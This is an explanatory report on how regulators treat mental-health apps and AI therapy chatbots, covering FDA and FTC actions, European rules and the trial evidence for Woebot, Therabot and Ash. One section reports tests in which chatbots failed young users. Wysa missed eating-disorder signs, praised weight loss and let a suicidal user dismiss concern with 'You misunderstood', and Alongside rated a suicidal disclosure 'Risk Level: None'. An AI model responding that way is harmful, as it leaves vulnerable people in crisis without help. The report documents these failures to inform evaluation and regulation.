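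On January 7 the agency withdrew a 2017 guidance called "Software as a Medical Device (SAMD): Clinical Evaluation". The guidance divided the evidence for medical software into three parts: a valid link between the software's output and the condition, proof that the software processes its data correctly, and proof that the output achieves its purpose in the patients concerned. The statute still requires a reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, but the withdrawal removed one of the few general explanations of how to provide that assurance.

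Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) interpreted the week's changes as a clear shift toward getting products to market faster and more cheaply. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, had said regulation needed to move "at Silicon Valley speed". Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) quoted him as saying the agency wouldn't shut down an information tool like ChatGPT over one inaccurate result, but would guard against major safety concerns.

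### What a regulated therapy app has to prove

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A low- or moderate-risk device can usually take the 510(k) route if it is as safe and effective as a similar device already lawfully on sale. If nothing similar exists, the maker can submit a De Novo request, which asks the agency to classify a new type of device. The maker of a generative AI therapist would have trouble finding a similar device to cite, so a moderate-risk one would more likely go through De Novo.

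The FDA's 2025 briefing describes evidence for therapy software much like what FTC staff want for a health claim, but gives more detail on the comparison group. To account for the placebo effect, trials of this software typically compare the app with a sham that matches it in appearance, length of use and everything else except the therapeutic element.

A sham-controlled trial is difficult to design for a chatbot. If the sham makes friendly conversation, it may comfort lonely participants. The trial then measures only the benefit the therapy adds to company, which may be small. With a dull or clumsy sham, participants will drop out or guess that they aren't getting the real therapy.

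A successful FDA review lets the company make a specific claim. The FDA cleared Rejoyn, a prescription app, for symptoms of major depressive disorder in adults aged 22 and older who take antidepressants, as an addition to clinician-managed outpatient care. The claim "treats depression" would omit the age limit, the medication and the clinician's role.

### The committee's imaginary patient

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee how it should handle generative AI in mental health. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none were for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than twenty digital mental-health devices, none of which used AI.

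The committee considered an imaginary patient with major depression who is often tearful, has repeatedly refused therapy and is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a chatbot for the patient to use alone at home. It is built on a large language model and imitates conversation with a therapist. The product is for adults aged 22 and over who aren't in therapy, so unlike Rejoyn, it would be the patient's only therapy.

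According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members thought such a product could shorten waits and reach people who now get no help. They also feared it would miss signs of danger, give unsafe advice or encourage dependence.

They wanted trials with stronger comparisons than a waiting list and as few exclusions as possible, so that participants would resemble the product's likely users. They wanted measures of daily functioning as well as scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale. They also asked how often the chatbot would miss a safety problem, since an average improvement in mood wouldn't reveal those failures. Testing would begin under a clinician's supervision, which would then be reduced in steps.

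John Torous, a psychiatrist on the committee, repeatedly raised the choice of comparison group. *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* (Craven, 2025) reports that he suggested comparing a chatbot with a chat on a non-medical topic, a medication or a walk. Each comparison would support a different claim. Showing that a chatbot works better than a walk would be an achievement, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide whether to prescribe the chatbot or a drug.

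The FDA partly addresses products whose language model changes after the trial by allowing a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the updates it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each might bring. It can then make those updates without a new application. Guerrieri asked how specific such a plan could be for generative AI, and what limits it should put on automatic updates.

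The speakers disagreed about who should check the updated product. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their process. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen wanted the agency to address changes in a model's behavior before authorization, because he thought it too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. Researchers from MIT proposed that companies let independent testers simulate a crisis with their models and see how the models respond. Outside testing seems the best protection against a company judging its own updates, though it can't show whether patients recover.

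The FDA then made its scenario harder by asking about selling the chatbot over the counter to people with diagnosed depression, then about letting it diagnose and treat depression by itself, and finally about letting it do so for several conditions related to sadness.

Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist at Baylor College of Medicine, said the over-the-counter proposal "would make me very nervous" and that he wouldn't consider it for moderate or severe depression without a health professional. The committee would consider it only for mild cases, with a reliable check that the buyer has a diagnosis. Ray Dorsey, another member, wanted years of safety data on thousands of people, since hundreds of thousands might use the product. Self-diagnosis would require ruling out other illnesses and detecting suicidal thoughts, and the members thought current AI could do neither reliably. When the FDA asked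 about children and adolescents, the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said the members were so concerned that "we don't know what to say."

Jacobson warned against allowing only prescription products or products for one diagnosis, since many patients have several conditions and millions already use general chatbots that have no safeguards designed for therapy. This is a good reason to compare a therapy chatbot with what people would otherwise use, but a weaker reason to skip the comparison, because a product that claims to treat depression may attract people who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

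### No authorization yet, but one product on the market

Moen checked the FDA's list on September 29, 2026, and found 1,614 AI-enabled devices. None was a generative AI product for a mental-health condition. In July the agency cleared Motivista, a prescription app for certain symptoms of schizophrenia, but it isn't conversational AI.

One generative AI therapist has nevertheless reached American patients with the FDA's knowledge. TEMPO is a pilot program in which the agency waives premarket authorization for selected devices while their makers collect data from ordinary use. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* describes one of these devices, Unpacked, a voice agent that gives Medicare patients 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone. Clinicians supervise the patients, and the company excludes people with suicidal thoughts,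 psychotic disorders or dementia, among others.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for their uses in the pilot, so selection for TEMPO can't substantiate a claim that Unpacked relieves depression. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that health providers must obtain enhanced consent from patients who use a pilot device. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), an article by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, nevertheless infers from Limbic's selection that the agency found the clinical evidence sufficient for the market. In a randomized study published by Limbic, clinicians rated the quality of single sessions with volunteers but didn't measure whether patients recovered.

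The FDA's general policy is still at an early stage. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that ranks generative AI by how much the software does, from providing information to acting by itself, and by how serious an error would be. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes a proposed "competency assessment", modeled loosely on the training of doctors, in which a product would pass laboratory tests and then demonstrate its performance in clinical conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the discussion paper's explanation that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing.

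Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't address which generative AI products count as devices. In the paper, the FDA does ask whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by early November.

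### Germany, Britain and the European Union

Germany already lets some health apps onto the market, and pays for them, for a limited time before their proof is complete. Under a 2019 law, doctors can prescribe apps from an official directory, and statutory health insurers cover the cost. An app must first qualify as a medical device under European rules. Its maker must also show a "positive effect on care", which can be a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage or access their care. Showing this effect normally requires a study comparing people who use the app with people who don't.

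A maker without a finished study can apply for a provisional listing if it has promising early data and a plan for a proper evaluation. It then has 12 months to deliver the results, with a possible extension of up to 12 more. If it can't show a benefit by then, the app is removed from the directory.

According to figures from the insurers' national association, the directory had admitted nearly 70 apps by the end of 2024. Only about a dozen had complete proof when they entered, and fewer than ten had since left. The others had supplied their proof later or were still within their trial period. Velibra, an app for anxiety disorders, was among the first to enter, in 2020, and already had its proof. The insurers complain that they must pay for apps with unproven benefits, at prices the makers largely set themselves in the first year. Still, the German deadline gives companies a strong reason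 to finish their trials, which makers of American wellness apps lack.

Under 2025 guidance from the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, digital mental-health technology is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose, such as treating anxiety, and does more than present simple information. Makers can certify the lowest-risk devices themselves, but an independent body must assess the rest.

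NICE, which advises the National Health Service on what to use, applies a further standard. It expects stronger evidence for tools that treat a condition than for tools that inform people about it. For a treatment, it looks for a good comparative study, preferably a randomized one. In 2023 it recommended that several digital therapies for depression and anxiety be used, with support from a practitioner or therapist, while their makers gathered more evidence.

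The European Union's Medical Device Regulation determines a product's intended purpose partly from its promotional material, so a marketing sentence can turn software into a device there too. Makers must support that purpose with a clinical evaluation. Article 7 bans text, names and pictures that may mislead users about what a device does or how safe it is. It also bans suggesting uses beyond the purpose covered by the device's assessment. A company whose app passed assessment as an insomnia treatment can't advertise it for depression, even if it has good internal data. Article 7 covers only devices, so an app marketed only for wellness falls under the consumer law on unfair practices instead.

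### Does the wellness category let makers avoid proof?

Critics think the wellness category gives developers more reason to word their claims carefully than to test their products. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue that many developers deliberately present chatbots as wellness or companionship products to avoid device rules, while people use them as mental-health tools whatever the label. Diana Zuckerman, president of a health research center, told the committee that the distinction between wellness products and medical devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A chatbot intended for relaxation keeps that intended use even if the user becomes suicidal.

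Makers reply that most conversations about stress carry little risk. Slingshot AI, which sells a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, asked the committee to affirm that generative AI wellness products can remain low risk under existing guidance. Its representative, the psychologist Hull, said that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them and that they should use it alongside professional care. Such notices may help mildly stressed users, but Zuckerman doubted that patients who avoid therapy would heed them.

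Small companies also told the committee that device review costs too much and takes too long. The head of CooperSoft asked for lower fees and more predictable requirements. The head of Kintsugi, which screens voices for signs of depression and anxiety, said that long reviews and uncertain insurance payments strain a start-up. National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) adds that rules designed for hardware fit badly with software that changes constantly, though review gives a company credibility that makers of wellness apps lack.

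The complaint about the burden of device regulation is strongest for updates. If every new version of a language model needed a fresh application, a company might keep patients on an old version to avoid the paperwork. The complaint is much weaker as a reason not to run a first trial. A company that advertises that its product "reduces anxiety" needs that trial under the FTC's rules anyway, so device regulation adds only the application, the quality controls, the wait and the monitoring.

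The maker of a wellness app therefore still needs proof, but nobody checks it before the app goes on sale. The FDA's briefing cites estimates of tens of thousands of mental-health apps, most of them unreviewed, and the FTC can investigate only a few. This lack of advance review seems reasonable for an app that plays rain sounds, but it's hard to defend for a chatbot that conducts something close to therapy. Germany's deadlines suggest that regulators can demand proof from such products without making every company wait until it is complete.

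The FDA could act against some of these chatbots without a new law, because it can infer intended use from a product's design as well as its advertising. General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Many people use them for emotional support, but the legal test depends on what the maker intends, and a company that sells an assistant for email and homework may never have offered it as a therapist.

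## What have health and mental-health apps claimed, and how have regulators responded?

The FTC usually challenges a health app's claims only after people have paid for the app. In January 2016 it settled with Lumos Labs, a San Francisco company that had sold brain-training games under the name Lumosity since 2007. The company could cite plenty of research, and much of the dispute was about whether that research supported the claims in its ads.

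### What Lumosity promised

Lumosity had more than 40 games, and the company recommended playing for 10 to 15 minutes several days a week. Subscriptions ran from $14.95 for a month to $299.95 for life. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), the company promised better performance in everyday tasks, at school, at work and in sport. It also claimed that the games delayed memory loss, protected against dementia, and reduced the mental effects of conditions such as stroke, ADHD and chemotherapy.

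The company made some of its dementia claims by implication. In a radio ad, it said that most people's memory declines with age, then added, "But your memory doesn't have to." On a subscription page headed "Benefits Everyone", it quoted a customer who had joined because their mother had early-onset Alzheimer's disease. It also bought search ads tied to words like "dementia", so people worried about the disease were likely to see them.

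Its website cited studies of 23 childhood cancer survivors, 18 girls with Turner syndrome, a genetic disorder, and 16 older adults with mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's. Two school projects were far larger, with 1,204 and 1,392 students. The company said the students who trained improved more on cognitive tests than those who had only their usual lessons.

Even if all those results were sound, they fell well short of supporting the ads' claims. The 16 older adults trained for eight to ten weeks and got better at a test of visual attention. To find out whether the games delay dementia, researchers would have needed to follow people for years and count how many developed it. The students' results were for cognitive tests, which aren't the same as grades.

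The company often filled such gaps with an argument. In one blog post, it said that Lumosity improved working memory and attention, that managers give higher ratings to people who are good at both, and that anyone hoping for a promotion might therefore want to train. Both premises could be true without the training helping anyone get promoted, because a link between these abilities and higher ratings doesn't mean that gains from training would raise a person's ratings.

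Some of the research wasn't about Lumosity. A post on aging described a study of nearly 1,000 people in which those with more education and similar mental stimulation were relatively protected against decline. The website also cited a 2002 study of brain training in more than 2,000 elderly adults, published five years before Lumosity went on sale.

Psychologists call it "transfer" when improvement on a trained task carries over to a different one. In its advice to other businesses about the case, the FTC asked whether a rising Lumosity score meant better memory and focus in daily life or only that the person had improved at the game. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill* (2016) warned the industry against implying that gains in a game carry over to real life.

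The FTC alleged that the promised benefits were false or unsubstantiated. The company had claimed that scientific studies proved many of these benefits, which is an establishment claim, and the FTC alleged that this claim was false. The FTC also objected to the testimonials. The company had obtained 46 of the 160 in its online marketing through contests, with prizes that included an iPad and a trip to San Francisco, and hadn't adequately disclosed this to readers.

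### The company's defense and the settlement

Lumos Labs didn't admit or deny the allegations. The company pointed out that the FTC hadn't challenged its claim to improve cognition, and said the settlement had no bearing on the rigor of its research (Alsever, 2016, *A Crackdown on Companies Claiming They Can Improve Your Brain?*).

By then the company had a better study. In a trial with 4,715 participants, people who played Lumosity scored higher on tests of short-term memory, working memory and problem solving than people who did crossword puzzles. Thomas Redick, a cognitive psychologist at Purdue University, thought it was perhaps the company's most rigorous study and praised its size and active comparison group. But the participants already had Lumosity accounts, so many may have expected the games to work better than a crossword. Redick saw little evidence that the games did more than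 make people slightly better at those games and at similar tasks.

The trial also did not resolve the FTC's main objection. Alzforum's *Game Over?* reported that nobody had published data showing that Lumosity's products meaningfully improved everyday life.

The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) imposed a $50 million judgment, but the company paid only $2 million because of its financial condition. The rest would fall due if the company was found to have misstated its finances. It also had to notify subscribers on automatic renewal who had joined between 2009 and 2014, and give them a one-step way to cancel.

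The order set two standards of evidence for future advertising. The company needs human clinical testing of a product before claiming that it improves performance at school, at work or in sport, delays age-related decline, or reduces impairment from a health condition. The tests must be randomized, adequately controlled, and blinded as far as practicable. The order doesn't specify how many trials are needed, leaving that to the standards of experts in the field.

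Claims about any other benefit need competent and reliable scientific evidence, but not necessarily a randomized trial. Rather oddly, this looser standard covers performance on everyday tasks, even though the complaint challenged that claim along with those about school and work. A company could describe remembering a client's name as either an everyday task or performance at work. A separate ban on misrepresenting research or falsely calling a benefit scientifically proven limits how far the company could exploit the difference between the two standards.

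The order binds only Lumos Labs, its founders and those working with them, but other app makers can treat it as a good guide to what the FTC would want from them.

### Apps that claimed to measure the body

Two other FTC cases, announced in February 2015 against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, involved capability claims, which are much easier to check than a promise to delay dementia. Users photographed a mole and entered some other information, and the app rated the melanoma risk as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence that the apps could assess this risk accurately or detect it early. MelApp's seller had also claimed that the app's accuracy was scientifically proven, according to the FTC's announcement of the final order.

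The main danger of such an app is a false "low," because the user may wait while a cancer spreads. A user who gets a false "high" will probably see a doctor and be told the mole is harmless. The settlements therefore required human clinical testing before the sellers could again claim that a device detects melanoma.

MelApp's seller gave up only $17,963, and the developer of Mole Detective and her company gave up only $3,930. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen voted against both cases. A British marketer of Mole Detective held out longer. When that marketer settled, the FTC said it had found no scientific evidence that the app could accurately assess melanoma risk. MelApp had gone on sale in 2011, about four years before the agency acted.

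Instant Blood Pressure sold far better. Users entered their age, sex, height and weight, put a finger over the phone's camera and held the phone against their chest. According to the FTC, the app's maker, Aura Labs, claimed the result was as accurate as a reading from an ordinary arm cuff. This resembles a claim of equivalence to a professional, but the comparison is with an instrument.

Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018) describe their earlier test of the app in *User experience of instant blood pressure*. In the summer and fall of 2015, they compared it with a validated monitor in clinic patients, following established guidelines for such devices. The app's systolic reading, the higher of the two numbers, was off by 12.4 points on average. An error of that size could make a true reading of 145 appear as 133, which is below the usual threshold of 140 for high blood pressure. The app put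 78 percent of high readings below that threshold.

Yet people downloaded the app more than 148,000 times, its last version had an average rating of four stars, and it spent 156 days among the 50 most-downloaded apps on iTunes. Plante and colleagues suspected that its errors contributed to its popularity. They asked 81 people to guess their blood pressure, use the app and then fill in a survey. Three quarters enjoyed using it and about half thought it was accurate. Participants whose reading was well above their guess were less likely to enjoy using the app than those whose reading was close.

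The study only partly supports the theory. People who got unexpectedly low readings didn't enjoy the app more than people who got the reading they expected, so the study is stronger evidence that bad news lowers users' enjoyment than that good news raises it. The sample was also small, and consisted of clinic patients who used the app briefly. But the study is a good reason not to accept star ratings as proof of accuracy, since the people giving them couldn't tell whether the number was right.

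The FTC alleged that the company's chief executive had left one of the five-star reviews himself, and that two satisfied users quoted on its website were relatives of a co-founder.

The 2016 settlement included a judgment of $595,945, close to the app's total sales, but the company paid nothing because it couldn't afford to. The company, which also called itself AuraLife, said in a public reply that the disagreement was over how to interpret instructional marketing material, and that the FTC hadn't disputed any performance figures the company had published. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's allegation that studies had found clinically significant differences between the app and a cuff. By then the app had been off iTunes for more than a year.

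The company could have discovered the problem before launch. The researchers enrolled 101 people in less than six weeks, and comparing the app with a cuff takes minutes per person. Such a test would have been a modest expense for a product that brought in more than $600,000.

### What mental-health apps say in the app stores

The FTC's cases concern a handful of companies. To see what apps typically claimed, Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues searched the Apple and Google stores for apps about depression, anxiety, self-harm, substance use and schizophrenia. They compared the store descriptions with the scientific literature (*Using science to sell apps*, 2019).

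MedCity News reported on a study of 73 highly ranked apps, 64 percent of which claimed to diagnose a condition, improve its symptoms or help users manage it. Scientific language was the most common form of support, at 44 percent, but a third of the apps that used it described techniques that the researchers couldn't find validated in the literature. Only two of the 73 offered evidence about the app itself, and the researchers rated that evidence below a randomized trial.

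A second review that year, *The Digital Psychiatrist* (Marshall, Dunstan and Bartik, 2019), looked beyond the top-ranked apps and examined the store descriptions of apps that claimed to treat anxiety or depression. It found that 3.41 percent had research to justify their claims of effectiveness, most of it done by people involved in developing the apps. Both reviews may slightly undercount the apps with supporting research, because a company with a decent trial might not mention it in the store, but it seems unlikely that many would leave out their best selling point.

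These figures predate apps built on large language models. In March 2026, KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* found about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's store, one of which charged $690 a year. Unlike Larsen and colleagues, it didn't grade the evidence for each app, so the two counts can't show whether the industry has become more or less careful.

The privacy policy of an app called OhSofia! AI Therapy Chat says that the app doesn't provide medical advice, diagnosis or treatment and is no substitute for professional care. Executives told the reporters that they didn't think such a combination was confusing, because the apps contain disclaimers. The FTC probably wouldn't accept this defense, since the disclaimer contradicts the product's name, much as the acne app's disclaimer contradicted its promise. Under the Lumosity order, a required disclosure in an app must be unavoidable, and users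 can easily skip a privacy policy.

Another app promised "immediate help during panic attacks". A third claimed that researchers had proven it effective and that it offered relief from anxiety and stress 2.3 times faster, without saying faster than what. The claim would be much stronger if the comparison were with a human therapist rather than with doing nothing. The company would also have to say what it counted as relief. A user might feel calmer after ten minutes with the app instead of 23 minutes without it, but be just as anxious the next morning either way.

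A label such as "clinical-grade AI" is even vaguer because it doesn't refer to any test or result. A customer could take it to mean that clinicians wrote the prompts, that the app recognizes emergencies as reliably as a clinician does, or that patients recover, and each meaning would need different evidence.

John Torous, the psychiatrist who sat on the FDA's advisory committee, told KFF Health News that many of these apps "overrepresent themselves" and that people who wrongly believe they've received treatment may delay getting it. But Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, stressed that most people who need care don't get any. Their lack of alternatives is a reason to want more good apps, but it also makes them easier to mislead.

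### Five apps tested with imaginary teenagers

A store description can show what a company claims, but someone has to use the app to find out how it behaves. The most detailed recent attempt to do this is *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, which worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. The report covers three apps that anyone could download (Wysa, Earkick and Youper) and two that schools provide to students (Alongside and Sonar).

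Five researchers and evaluators took part between January and April 2026, and the researchers posed as users aged 8 to 15. They began with ordinary troubles such as schoolwork and friendships before moving on to more serious ones. Their more than 3,100 exchanges covered 13 conditions and concerns, from anxiety to psychosis. In some conversations they disclosed a problem outright, in others they let it emerge over several messages, and in others they admitted to something and then took it back. Stanford psychiatrists reviewed all the transcripts against clinical standards.

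Some claims held up. Wysa, Alongside and Sonar answered accurately when users asked whether they were talking to a real person, and stayed on the subject of mental health. The two school products also provided the human backup they promised. When researchers simulated a crisis, a person called the user's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

Sonar's result, however, is mostly evidence about its trained coaches, who are responsible for every message a student receives. The AI suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside, by contrast, lets students talk to a chatbot. Its software labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counselor glancing at the dashboard might not have looked further.

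The claim that clinical design makes an app safer did not hold for any of the three consumer products. Wysa's maker says the app uses evidence-based techniques, including cognitive behavioral therapy. One tester told Wysa about vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, a recognized sign of repeated self-induced vomiting. Wysa asked how the tester felt about the changes in running and eating. It began its crisis procedure only when the tester named a laxative, and in one exchange it congratulated the tester on losing weight.

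Wysa's crisis procedure also had flaws. After a user expressed suicidal intent, the app offered a list of replies that included "You misunderstood". Testers who chose it could move straight to another subject, whereas a clinician would ask more questions before accepting a denial. The app also once lost a safety plan that a tester had made earlier the same day.

Common Sense Media rated Wysa's overall risk to young people "unacceptable", Alongside's "low" and Sonar's "minimal". Wysa's maker has published dozens of peer-reviewed papers, more than most of its competitors. But much of that research observed particular groups of adults, such as orthopedic patients, while the app accepts users from the age of 13 and doesn't ask how old they are. Studies of adults can support claims about adults, but they don't show whether the app will notice that a 13-year-old has bulimia.

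The researchers used one account for each app, apart from three for Alongside, and posed as teenagers, so the results can't show how often real teenagers encounter these failures or whether anybody's health improves. Wysa also sells a separate service for young people with human oversight, which the assessment didn't cover. The institute that published the assessment gets some of its funding from industry, including makers of technologies it reviews, though it says these funders have no influence over the results. These limits don't excuse the failures. A company that advertises clinical expertise should be able to show that its app responds properly to well-known warning signs, and it could start with a few hundred scripted conversations, which would cost little.

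Even the safer products had little evidence for their outcome claims. Sonar had no peer-reviewed studies. It cited a 33 percent fall in referrals to clinicians at partner schools, which might mean that students were doing better or that coaches were handling problems a clinician should have seen. Alongside's maker cited better well-being and fewer absences. In the largest study of the app, students' distress had fallen after a month, but across the full sample the improvement didn't last to three months.

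Earkick and Youper had disappeared from app stores by the end of April. Together they had reported more than 3 million users, who got no warning and no referral to other care. Youper disappeared shortly after Common Sense Media sent all five companies its preliminary findings, but neither company publicly explained its decision, so the timing may be a coincidence.

### Rules about names, and claims nobody has checked

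The FTC's advertising rules cover health and mental-health apps, and the FDA's device rules can too. Common Sense Media therefore overstated the law when it concluded that any company can describe its product as therapy or evidence-based care "with no regulatory consequence". Its conclusion more accurately describes what happens before a consumer app goes on sale.

Nevada, Illinois and California have responded with laws that bar apps from describing their chatbots as therapists or mental-health professionals, KFF Health News reported. Jovan Jackson, a Nevada legislator who co-wrote his state's law, argued that therapy is a profession that people study and get licensed for. These laws don't address other misleading claims, so a company could stop calling its chatbot a therapist and still promise relief that is 2.3 times faster.

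In its May 2026 recommendations, Common Sense Media urged the FTC to review mental-health apps' marketing for unsupported claims of clinical benefit. It also asked the FTC to open a study of mental-health chatbots under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, as the FTC had already done for AI companions. Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without first accusing them of anything, so it could ask every maker that advertises a "proven" app for its evidence, including any trials.

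## What do trials of therapy chatbots show, and which claims do they support?

If the FTC demanded evidence from every maker of a "proven" mental-health app, some could now provide randomized trials of chatbots. Researchers have published dozens of these trials since 2017, and in most of them users' depression eased. How much of that improvement can be attributed to the chatbot depends largely on what the comparison group did during the trial.

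### What a five-point drop is worth

Suppose Quillow's company recruits people with moderate depression and measures their symptoms with the PHQ-9, a nine-question scale from 0 to 27. After eight weeks, the users' average score has fallen from 15 to 10. The company can truthfully advertise a drop of 5 points, or a third. But over the same period, the average score in a second group, randomly assigned to a waiting list, has fallen from 15 to 12. Quillow's users improved by only 2 points more than the people who waited, and the other 3 points of improvement would probably have happened without Quillow.

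Waiting-list groups improve partly because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Studies that admit only people above a cut-off score increase this improvement, since some of those who qualify were just having a bad week.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide a difference in scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. They call the result Cohen's d, or Hedges' g after a small correction. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. If the standard deviation is 6, Quillow's 2-point advantage over waiting is an effect of 0.33. The 5-point drop gives 0.83, so the company could use real figures to call its effect "large".

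Suppose a third group talks to a friendly chatbot that offers no therapy, and their scores fall from 15 to 11. Quillow's therapeutic content then accounts for 1 point of its advantage, and things like attention and the expectation of help account for the other. Users may not care where the relief comes from, but it matters a good deal to a company that advertises its therapeutic techniques, or that charges for an app when a free chatbot would do nearly as well.

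Detecting a small difference also takes a large trial. The company needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual threshold of significance, and about 565 in each group for a 1-point difference.

### Woebot, from first trial to closure

Woebot was a scripted chatbot that led users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university social media site. They randomly assigned 34 to use Woebot for two weeks and directed the rest to an e-book about depression. Depression fell further in the Woebot group, with an effect size of about 0.44. However, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a narrative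 review, notes that anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

An e-book is a somewhat tougher comparison than a waiting list because its readers at least get something. But everyone in the trial knew which one they had, and people probably expect less from an e-book than from a new chatbot. Darcy was also Woebot's founder. The trial was a reasonable start for a new product, but it provides weak support for advertising claims, particularly claims about anxiety.

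A later trial compared four weeks of Woebot with a clinician-led therapy group and reported that the chatbot was "noninferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, found that the trial reported no effect size or significance testing for that comparison, so the result is weak evidence of noninferiority.

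In 2021 the FDA gave Woebot's treatment for postpartum depression a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorize sale. The company never obtained FDA authorization for its consumer app. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company emailed users in April 2025 to say it would retire the app on June 30.

Darcy told Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, that the therapy chatbot shut down because of the cost and challenge of meeting the FDA's requirements. The other reason was that the company wanted to use language models, according to ClearHealthCosts, but the FDA hadn't made clear how it would regulate them. In STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025), Darcy added that AI was moving faster than the agency's ability to regulate it.

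This is the founder's account, and a company that closes may have commercial reasons it prefers not to discuss. The account is still plausible. Woebot had to choose between an aging scripted chatbot and a new technology with no clear route to authorization, while rivals could start selling apps built on language models by calling them wellness products.

### Therabot and Ash

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College that generates its own replies. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to Therabot or a waiting list, prompted the Therabot users daily, and measured symptoms after four and eight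 weeks.

*Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review by Campbell, a medical student, reports effect sizes for depression of 0.85 at four weeks and 0.90 at eight. The effect sizes were 0.79 and 0.84 for anxiety, and 0.63 and 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms. These large effects come from a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported a different number, a 51 percent average fall in depression symptoms. That figure compares users with their own earlier scores, so it includes any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot, as Quillow's 5 points do. Campbell compared Therabot's effects with a figure of 0.85 for psychotherapy and judged that they approached or matched it. Such a match means little unless the psychotherapy trials used similar patients and similar comparison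 groups.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot. The study had no comparison group. Participants' average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.45 to 10.21 after ten weeks, almost exactly the drop in the Quillow example. The before-and-after effect size was 0.93. That isn't directly comparable with Therabot's 0.90, because only Therabot's figure subtracts the waiting group's improvement.

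Hull and colleagues acknowledged that natural recovery or placebo effects could explain some of the improvement. They argued that it was still larger than the average placebo effect in other digital studies (0.28) and larger than the 16 percent improvement typical of control groups in therapy trials. This comparison makes it less likely that Ash did nothing. But the control groups came from other studies, whose participants hadn't answered Slingshot's advertisements, and the comparison can't separate the effect of Ash from that of other help its users were getting. About a quarter of them were also in psychotherapy, and 37 percent took psychiatric medication.

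Missing data make the size of the drop uncertain too. Only 159 of the 299 participants supplied a PHQ-9 score at ten weeks. If the other 140 hadn't improved at all, the average drop would have been about 2.8 points instead of 5.2. That assumption is pessimistic, because the researchers found no significant link between missing surveys and people's earlier scores. But they included only people who had completed at least one follow-up, so the 299 don't include anyone who tried Ash and left at once.

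Participants also fared unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Using a statistical model, the researchers sorted 57 percent of them into a group labeled non-responders, 37 percent into one that improved and 6 percent into one that improved rapidly. In the two groups that improved, greater use of Ash was associated with greater improvement. Talking to Ash may have helped them, or feeling better may have made it easier to keep talking.

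Slingshot's later studies are bigger, but they still don't establish that its chatbot helps users. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users for four weeks, again with no comparison group, and measured outcomes such as sleep and life satisfaction with a single question each. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared active users with people who registered but never became active. The active users reported better health, but the paper warns against a causal reading because people had sorted themselves into the two groups.

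### Larger and harder tests in 2026

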